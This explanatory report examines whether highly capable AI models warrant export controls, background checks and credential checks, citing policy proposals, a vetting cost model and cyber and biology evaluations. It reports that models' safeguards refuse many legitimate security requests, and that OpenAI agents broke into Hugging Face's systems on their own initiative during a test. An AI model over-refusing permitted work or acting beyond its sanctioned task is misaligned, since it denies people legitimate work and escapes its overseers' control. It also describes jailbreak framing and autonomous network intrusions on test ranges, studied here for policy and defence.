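# Will highly capable AI models require export controls, background checks and credential verification?

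## What do export controls, background checks and credential checks mean for an AI model?

Access controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules about who may use an AI model or hold a copy of it. The companies behind the first popular chatbots let almost anyone sign up. Their models have since become much better at finding flaws in software and answering hard questions in biology. These skills are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful work. Some researchers, executives and officials now argue that access to the strongest models should depend on a person's nationality, record or qualifications. Governments already set such conditions for access to weapons technology, dangerous pathogens and state secrets. An AI model differs from a physical item such as a vial or a missile part, though, and how to guard it depends largely on what a company provides when it gives someone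 access.

### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI built some years before ChatGPT, had 1.5 billion weights and learned from the text of eight million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking permission. They can also alter the model by training it further on material they choose, which is called fine-tuning.

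A company can let people use a model without giving them the file that contains its weights. Under hosted access, that file stays on the company's computers, and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. The Chinese company Alibaba releases its Qwen models this way, and they are the most downloaded family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI. The difference matters most when a company regrets serving a customer, because it can quickly close a hosted account but nobody can recall a downloaded file.

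Companies also use safeguards to try to stop their models from helping with harmful tasks, whoever is asking. They filter a model's inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and train the model to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. A company that hosts its model can watch for jailbreaks and patch them, but a user who runs an open-weight model can leave out the filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

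Even a safeguard that nobody can jailbreak is limited if it judges only the request. The engineer who maintains a server and someone planning to break into it may send the same request to find a weak point in its software. Vetting is an attempt to tell them apart by checking the person instead of the request.

### Three controls and what each one establishes

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending a technology to certain countries or sharing it with certain foreign persons. In US law a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, and the term also covers foreign organisations. An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a foreign engineer at the next desk, US law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, called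 a "deemed export". Discussing the code with the engineer also counts, under the *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part of the rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If the engineer has two foreign nationalities, the home country is generally the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed-export rule does not apply to naturalised Americans or US permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

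In a background check, an investigator looks into a person's criminal record, contacts and finances to judge whether they are likely to do harm or yield to pressure from someone who will. In biology, for example, the US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain highly dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government, and its security risk assessments are meant to keep possible bad actors away from the material. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) cites this programme as a precedent for controlling AI while it is still under development.

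Identity verification, which banks call know-your-customer, establishes that a user is the person or organisation they claim to be. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes a process in which applicants supply evidence that reliably identifies them, with different requirements for each of three levels of assurance. Credential verification also checks whether the user has a job, qualification or institutional affiliation that would give them a legitimate need for access. For example, a virologist could prove her identity with a passport and her profession with a letter from her university, but neither document would show what she will do with the model's answers.

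A person can pass one of these controls and fail another, though people often call them all "vetting". For example, a Chinese doctoral student who works on vaccines in Boston might have a real passport, a post her university confirms, and a clean background check. Showing her controlled source code would still count as an export to China. If she became a permanent resident, the deemed-export rule would stop applying to her, even if her knowledge and intentions stayed the same. An American laboratory technician with the same training and a grudge against his employer would pass the export-control and credential checks, because he is not a foreign person and his identity and job are genuine. Only a background check might catch him, and only if the grudge has left a trace.

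Someone using a stolen identity can pass nationality and background checks because the company is looking up another person's records. The company therefore has to verify identity before it can rely on the other checks, even though an identity check alone establishes very little about risk.

US export rules partly allow for the fact that nationality is a poor guide to trustworthiness. A foreign company that lawfully holds controlled American technology may not need a separate licence to share it with an employee from a third country if the employee has a security clearance from the company's own government. Alternatively, the company can screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, such as regular travel there, business relationships or a salary. Under this provision of the BIS rules, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access", but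 an employee with such contacts is presumed to be a risk. The provision in effect makes a background check part of an export control.

### Who the controls fall on

The general public nearly always uses AI models through a hosted account or by downloading an open-weight model. Vetting hosted users means collecting documents from very large numbers of people, most of whom want help with an essay or a spreadsheet, so it imposes a heavy burden for little benefit. Tiered access is less burdensome because everyone gets a model with strong safeguards, and only those who want more go through checks.

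Specialist users want more from a model than ordinary safeguards allow. A security researcher writes attack code to prove that a flaw is real, and a biologist may need to know how a virus escapes immunity in order to design a vaccine against it. Safeguards get in their way because their work resembles misuse. Outside evaluators, who test models for safety and security, have a similar need, and RUSI counts them as a separate community from the cyber defenders and the governments that want to inspect a model. For all of these users, credentials matter most, because nationality may have no bearing on whether the need is genuine.

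Some staff at AI companies can reach the weights or the training code directly, so filters on a public website can't stop them from copying the files. The relevant tools for staff are background checks of the kind that governments use for secret work, and deemed-export rules for employees who are foreign persons. When the customer is a foreign firm or government, a passport check on whoever opens the account reveals little about the organisation, so the check has to cover who owns or directs it and whether it is acting for someone else.

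Vetting people is also distinct from testing models. Before a release, developers or outside experts can test whether a model could help someone design a weapon, for example, and whether its safeguards hold. The results don't settle who should have access to the model. Anderljung and colleagues propose linking restrictions to test results. If testers judge severe risks extremely unlikely, the model needs no extra restrictions. If the results are uncertain, the developer monitors the model closely and may keep the weights from high-risk parties. If testers find severe risks alongside safe uses, the developer may have to run know-your-customer checks on users, among other measures. Their example is an assistant that can help generate vaccines but could also predict which variants of a pathogen would evade a vaccine. If nobody can reduce the risks with enough confidence, the company should not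 deploy the model at all. On this view, vetting is for models that testing shows are too dangerous to release to everyone but useful and safe enough to release to some users.

### How the idea developed, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but declined to publish its full weights, citing the risk that people would use it for misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It released a much smaller version instead. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that language researchers reacted largely negatively to the decision, and that some thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity.

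OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching what happened. Meanwhile, it shared the unreleased versions with selected partners. By August, the partners included four research organisations, among them Cornell University and a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, and OpenAI had drawn up a legal agreement for sharing models between organisations. OpenAI said it had also spoken by then with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own. In November it published the full weights, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". According to OpenAI, however, the Middlebury researchers had shown that fine-tuned versions could produce propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism.

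The GPT-2 trial is limited evidence on whether withholding a model works, because GPT-2 was weak, the trial lasted nine months, and OpenAI conceded that it could not see every threat. But the trial established a practice that later schemes adopted, in which a company gives a stronger model to chosen institutions before the public gets it. It also ran into the problem that other people can build the same model.

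Staged release still ended with the model file available to everyone. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers instead offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their systems. The developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane's plain-language summary, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, presented this as a way out of the dilemma that labs face once a model has a broad range of capabilities. Structured access also makes vetting decisions reversible, because a company can admit a user, see what they do with the model, and then withdraw access.

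In 2023 the discussion moved to Washington, where the preferred term was "licence". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to create a federal agency to license and audit AI models, according to Fortune (2025). Under a more detailed proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, a developer would need a government licence to deploy a highly capable model widely, and perhaps even to build one, since thieves can steal a model before its release. They compared this with the permissions that governments require in aviation, drug manufacturing and banking, and would have reserved it for the highest-risk activities. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation. Its first pillar was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The framework would also have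 limited exports of AI technology to adversaries, according to its entry in the AGORA policy database, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which lists it as a proposal, not enacted law.

These licences were for developers. A company would have had to satisfy a regulator about its model and its security, but users of the finished product would not have needed a licence. Anderljung and colleagues list identity checks on users as one of several possible safeguards. They also quote Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted rules under which tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world, including to our competitors". Altman was less enthusiastic when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. He told lawmakers to keep doing what had worked for so long, and Fortune judged his testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023.

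The proposal that came closest to checking customers was about computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) noted that the US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, yet Chinese firms could rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim proposed checks on customers approaching a threshold, set at roughly the computation used to train models like GPT-4. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they could tell when a customer was near the threshold without looking at the customer's data. They would then collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the nationality, home address and identity number of every real owner. They would check these details against official registries, ask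 in broad terms what the computing power was for, and report high-risk customers to the government.

The proposed checks covered identity, nationality and purpose, but not criminal records or professional qualifications. Egan and Heim acknowledged that a company can collect statements of purpose but will struggle to verify them, particularly since some cloud services prevent the provider from seeing what a customer is doing. A customer could also split a large project into pieces that each fall below the threshold, much as money launderers break up bank deposits. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to the cloud, partly because a provider can switch off rented computing at any time, whereas a government cannot take back an exported chip. Their scheme covered training new models but not using finished ones, so it might have caught a foreign military building a rival to GPT-4 but would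 have missed a lone user asking GPT-4 for help with a weapon.

By 2026, both companies and governments were restricting access to finished models. RUSI describes company programmes that limited access to approved security researchers, and a US export control directive in June 2026 against access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models.

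## Why might more capable models make access controls necessary?

The usual case for checking who uses a model has five steps:

1. AI models are becoming able to help people cause mass harm, for instance by disabling a power grid or making a dangerous virus.
2. A defender and an attacker can send a model the same request, so rules that treat all users alike cannot separate them.
3. Refusing that request for everyone would waste large benefits.
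4. Access to these abilities must therefore depend on who is asking.
5. Someone must therefore check each user's identity, purpose or nationality.

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that strict, indefinite limits on access to advanced AI are the wrong response to misuse. She nonetheless agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them.

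The help a model gives an attacker should be measured as uplift, meaning how much better a person can do a harmful task with the model than without it. A very knowledgeable model may provide little uplift if lack of knowledge was never the main obstacle. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill.

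### Can a model tell a defender from an attacker?

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, a question that is harmless or harmful depending on who asks it. An attacker can break an obviously harmful question, such as how to hide a virus from the immune system, into several innocent-looking ones like this. A model whose safeguards would block the whole question may answer every part.

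The problem also arises in everyday use. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) notes that the same model may be asked to polish a scam email for one user and to draft a reply that wastes a scammer's time for another. If a company's only response is to tune the model to refuse more scammers, the model will also refuse more of the people they target.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models handle such requests in cybersecurity. For each of 430 known software flaws, the researchers asked ten models to explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit that uses it for an attack. Three security experts scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring someone to a working attack. The researchers counted all explanations, and proofs of concept scored 1 or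 2, as safe and everything else as risky.

Five of the seven models whose developers keep the weights private refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. A crude rule that allowed every explanation and refused everything else would have scored slightly better than the best of the ten models. The three open-weight models hardly ever refused, and they completed 59–64% of the risky requests on tasks that the researchers could check automatically.

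Telling the model who was asking did not help much. On a smaller set of tasks, the researchers added a sentence saying the user was, for example, a student doing a lab assignment or a professional testing a client's security. Three of the five models tested barely changed. Of the other two, Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, helped with fewer safe requests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones. Such claims are unreliable because an attacker can type the same sentence.

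This is good evidence that current safeguards are blunt, but it doesn't show that every dual-use request needs an identity check. The experts scored the proofs of concept without knowing anything about a user, and any two of them agreed 82% of the time on whether a given one was safe or risky. Their scores also reflected practical risk. When the researchers gave the Chinese model DeepSeek working proofs of concept with the highest score, it built 26 successful exploits out of 27, up from 15. A filter that judged content as well as these experts could therefore allow many of the requests that companies now refuse, and identity checks would be needed only for the rest.

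Filters may be less useful in biology. Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and users give them sequences to analyse or extend. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), these models cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model, such as vetting researchers.

### What does refusing everyone cost?

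In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. To work out what had happened, the company's security team analysed a log of more than 17,000 events, many containing real attack commands. The team first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

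The hosted models might have helped the security team if it had already been vetted. But vetting customers would not have prevented the attack. Saebo and colleagues report that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which had acted on their own initiative during a test of their hacking skills. The argument for vetting is about people who misuse a model, so it doesn't apply when a model causes harm without a malicious user.

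Over the years, many dangerous cybersecurity tools have turned out to be worth sharing. Fuzzers, which anyone can download, feed software malformed inputs until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that fuzzers became core defensive tools because defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to the systems being tested. They concede that the early years of internet attacks were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

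The loss from refusing legitimate requests is harder to judge in biology. Wybitul estimates that only about 0.85% of requests to a general-purpose model concern pathogens, so refusing them all would leave most users unaffected. But those affected would include people working on vaccines and treatments, so even a small number of refusals could do a lot of harm.

### Does it follow that someone must check the user?

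Vetting is easiest to defend when it gives people access they would not otherwise have. Wybitul notes that a company can limit verification to requests it would otherwise refuse. A legitimate user can then either accept the refusal or complete the check and get an answer. No user is worse off, and the public is no less safe provided that the check stops nearly all attackers. Requiring proof of identity for questions that a model now answers for anyone needs a stronger justification, because it takes away access that legitimate users already have.

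The argument also leaves out some alternatives to access controls. A company could keep a very capable hacking model to itself, use it to attack a hospital's network with the hospital's permission, and report the weaknesses to the hospital so it can fix them. Governments can also make attacks harder to complete, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment, both of which Toner suggests. Better filters might also replace some vetting.

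Even if access should depend on the user, a check may not show whether someone can be trusted. Wybitul estimates that identity checks cost less than $2 per person, but they would mainly deter misuse and help investigators afterwards. For the riskiest biology, Wybitul would require an existing qualification, such as a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models respond to biological requests, lists problems with this approach: people can share or fake credentials, and it is hard to verify someone's intent as well as their identity.

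Nationality is even less connected to the argument, because none of the first four steps mentions countries. The argument supports export controls only if the danger comes largely from foreign governments or people working for them. Otherwise, a nationality rule mainly stops people such as the staff of a foreign hospital from defending themselves.

### When would vetting be worth its cost?

A simple calculation can show which of these doubts matters most. For each user, let:

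- b be the benefit they get from the model
- p be the chance that they use it to cause a catastrophe
- h be the cost of that catastrophe
- s be the share of the harm that would happen anyway, with other tools
- f be the share of the benefit that vetting destroys, through delays and wrongful refusals
- c be the cost of the check
- d be the share of dangerous users that the check stops

Compared with open access, vetting pays when

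p × h × (1 − s) × d > f × b + c

The left side is the expected harm that vetting prevents per user, and the right side is what vetting costs per user.

Suppose b is $1,000, p is 1 in 10 million, f is 0.2, c is $200 and d is 0.95. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them. Vetting then costs $400 per user: $200 in lost benefits and $200 for the check. For 10 million users, the total is $4 billion, and on average one of those users would cause a catastrophe without vetting. The check stops 95% of such people, so vetting breaks even when the avoidable harm from one catastrophe, h × (1 − s), is about $4.2 billion.

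| Cost of a catastrophe (h) | Share that would happen anyway (s) | Harm prevented per user | Cost of vetting per user | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0 | $95 | $400 | Open access |
| $100 billion | 0 | $9,500 | $400 | Vetting |
| $100 billion | 0.99 | $95 | $400 | Open access |

In the last row, a catastrophe is just as severe, but 99% of the harm would happen even without this model, perhaps because attackers could download a similar one. Vetting therefore prevents no more harm than in the first row.

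Under the same numbers, refusing everyone is wasteful only if the avoidable harm is below $120 billion. Above that, refusal is better than vetting. It costs the full $1,000 of benefit per user, but it stops the 5% of dangerous users who would get through a check. If a single misuse could kill millions of people, a check that misses one attacker in twenty may not be good enough, and the same reasoning would then favor giving the ability to nobody.

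Narrow checks do much better than broad ones. Suppose only one user in a hundred wants the dangerous function, and this group includes all the dangerous users. If the company checks only this group, p rises to 1 in 100,000 and the break-even harm falls to about $42 million. Specialists probably gain more than $1,000 each from the function, though, which would raise the break-even harm.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that access must depend on who is asking, because it assumes that an attacker turned away by one company can't get the same help elsewhere. If s, the share of harm that would happen anyway, were 99%, a catastrophe would have to cost about $420 billion, rather than $4.2 billion, before vetting was worthwhile. Vetting that stopped half of dangerous users instead of 95% would raise the threshold only to $8 billion. An error in p could matter as much as an error in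 s, though it could go in either direction. For any given ability, s is likely to rise with time, because the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. Toner says that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

### Three proposals for restricting access

Differential access, an approach set out for cybersecurity in 2025, aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers. The developer assesses how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, then decides which defenders could use it securely and would protect the most people. The developer promotes wide use of low-risk abilities, manages access to riskier ones, and denies access to the most dangerous by default, while still looking for a few defenders to let in. A maker of widely used operating systems might get a model with few safeguards, while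 an independent security researcher could ask for proofs of concept but not for a plan to attack a particular target. Everyone else would get a model with the ordinary safeguards.

Supporters worry about an "offensive overhang", in which companies withhold powerful models from defenders while attackers steal them or build their own. Differential access can be useful even if attackers will soon have a similar model, because defenders who get access six months earlier can use that time to fix flaws. Its main weakness is that the organisations best able to pass the vetting tend to be the best protected already. Water utilities and schools often lack the staff to use such a model, so they would have to rely on the companies that supply their software.

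Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and other malicious actors, much as governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. As Toner summarises it, their 2025 proposal is to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models that people could misuse, and build safeguards into the models. The reasoning is that even one successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people and that society is not ready to prevent it. If that is right, even expensive controls would be justified, provided they worked.

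Toner objects that access controls would become more invasive and less effective until they stopped working. A rule aimed at the most advanced models can focus on the few organisations with enormous computing clusters, but preventing terrorists from getting help with smallpox means restricting a fixed level of ability, even as it becomes cheaper to achieve. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She still supports delaying the spread of dangerous abilities for a limited period, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", so that governments and companies can prepare. She concedes that if AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short to prevent a disaster.

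A third proposal would apply to AI in general. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to cause serious harm. They describe three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could use it anonymously or download it.
- **AI for Exploration** would serve researchers and businesses, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as its abilities grow.
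- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** would be available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, and nobody could download its weights.

Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers, because developers' self-assessments lack outside verification. Each system would get separate scores for its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest score would decide the tier, so a company could not move a frontier model into the learning tier by selling it to schools.

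Toh and Jain's rule is cautious, but it omits the benefits that people would lose when access is restricted. In its mathematical version, the permitted breadth of access depends on a system's risks and on how safe it has proved to be. Because they score whole systems, a model's skill at hacking could also restrict its use for writing essays. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands, that model weights leak, and that some developers will publish theirs regardless. They expect it to make the spread of frontier models slower and more expensive, but not to stop it.

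### Will controls come, and should they?

Governments may impose access controls even if the argument for them is wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strict limits on the spread of AI but can see why governments would choose them. Preparing society for attacks takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is not good at. An order restricting a few AI companies is quicker, and it puts the burden on the companies that people blame for the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policymakers who don't invest in preparation may be forced into harsher measures later.

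OpenAI expects "the need for more expansive defenses for future models", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. This is a recommendation as well as a prediction. A developer is well placed to know what its next model will do, but by saying "need", OpenAI also assumes that the defences are justified. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that by April 2026 OpenAI was focusing less on limiting what its models could do and more on verifying who could use their most sensitive abilities.

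Both the prediction and the recommendation are easier to defend for some functions of some models than for all capable models. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a scheme based on identity and trust for "enhanced cyber capabilities", which leaves room for other people to use its models without the same checks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that AI security will end up looking more like fraud prevention than nuclear nonproliferation. Banks, for example, check customers and watch for suspicious payments, but they don't try to keep the public from having accounts.

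Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of stronger government controls to say in advance where they would stop. They ask whether supporters would ban powerful open-weight models, require government approval for every release, or restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if supporters cannot name a limit, people should expect the demands to grow as models improve.

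## How dangerous are the capabilities in question?

The case for vetting starts from the claim that AI models are becoming able to help people cause mass harm. The evidence is now strong for hacking, because in 2026 models broke into well-protected computer systems without human help. The evidence is more mixed for biology. The best models outscore most PhD scientists on written questions about laboratory work, but it is much less clear that they enable an untrained person to do it.

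### Breaking into a protected network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models have solved the institute's hardest range.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The corporate, management and research divisions have separate account systems, so an intruder in one does not automatically control the others. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software watches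 for attacks. Each model started with a machine on the network but no network login. Its goal was to gain control of the research division's Windows computers by recovering a scrambled form of the password for that division's main administrator account.

AISI gave the models only this goal. Its earlier ranges contained a chain of weaknesses for a model to find, but Zero Energy had "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The table combines the costs and times from Zorz with the number of runs from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

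| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 12 (an unrelated fault stopped the other) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model | None | – | – |

To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments on them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range.

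Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was responding to alarms. A Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

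The test may also have been harder because the range had no real users to trick and no build-up of old systems, both of which can give attackers a way into a real company. AISI also thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the model could improve the results. It tested the models working alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

The result is a large advance on what AISI found in April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The first version of Mythos that AISI tested finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system,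 succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also tracks progress by estimating how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means a nearly sixfold increase each year. Newer models have since outpaced its projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

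### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

OpenAI rates its models under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that each level of dangerous ability requires. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks that use them.
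- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later, with the most advanced hacking functions limited to selected users. The rating describes what a model can do, not how likely an attack is, and OpenAI can still release a Critical model if it judges the safeguards good enough.

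The most direct evidence for the rating comes from laboratory tests in which Astra attacked real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a web browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The finished attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a malicious file. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

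Benchmark scores are harder to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, but OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about some of them in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory instead. It scored 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Even on that version, it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

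Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, set GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on mobile phones and cloud databases, but none were against fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could still pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

The public evidence that OpenAI's first condition has been met is fairly limited, because the condition requires success against many well-protected systems and OpenAI describes only two. The evidence for the second condition is stronger. The models beat AISI's network when given only a goal, and that network was well protected apart from its router and its lack of defenders.

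### Can models help someone make a biological weapon?

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could help a novice attacker produce a known pathogen, and "Critical" if it could help an expert create a new one. OpenAI has safeguards in place for the High level and is preparing for later models that might reach Critical.

One test for the lower level covers the practical knowledge that scientists gain in the lab. OpenAI had PhD scientists write out 52 procedures from their own lab work, add realistic mistakes and describe the failed results. A model has to work out what went wrong. Astra answered 48% of the 156 questions correctly, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals. When 12 other PhD scientists took the test, their 80th-percentile score was 36%.

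SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also tested Astra before its release. One test concerned how to get a dangerous order past DNA suppliers' screening. A version of Astra without the usual refusals scored 0.728, against 0.726 for the equivalent version of GPT-5.6 Sol. One of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks, but reviewers were unsure whether the plan would work in practice.

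Astra fell short on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level. Each test requires the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments.

| What the model predicts | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a virus will package properly | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How mutations affect the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells using proteins from different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
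| Which mutations will appear as a virus and its bacterial host's DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

These thresholds are partly guesswork. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on three of them and says they were difficult to set. The tasks are also safer substitutes for weapons work, so neither passing nor failing them would prove whether a model could help design a new pathogen.

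All these tests measure what a model can answer, not its uplift. The research organisation Active Site measured uplift in a laboratory between June and August 2025 and published the results as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The novices attempted tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

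About 5% of the group with AI completed the whole process, compared with about 7% of the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. Across the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so it may have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

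The trial is the best of this evidence on whether a chatbot can enable a novice to do a virologist's work, and the models of mid-2025 mostly could not. Astra came out a year later. Its higher scores on written tests cannot show how a similar group would do with its help, because an untrained person may not notice that a cell culture looks wrong, and so not ask about it.

Models may help trained scientists sooner than novices, because scientists already know how to carry out a suggestion. OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Red Queen Bio had GPT-5, a 2025 model, improve a procedure for cloning DNA. Over several rounds it proposed changes and used the laboratory results to refine its approach, and it introduced a mechanism that nobody had explored before, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology*. This was not an uplift trial, and the procedure was not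 dangerous, but the result suggests that a test on novices could miss some of the risk.

### Why test results and real harm can differ

An attacker who can find a way into a network still has to avoid being caught. AISI acknowledged that, as of mid-2026, its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy still had nobody responding to alarms. A typical run there lasted at least 15 hours, which might give a real security team time to notice. Irregular's results suggest that stealth is a weak point. In its tests, Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52% of evasion tasks, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

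In biology, someone with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They also have to make each new batch of a pathogen, whereas a working hacking tool can be copied with almost no effort. But a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so an attacker might need to succeed only once.

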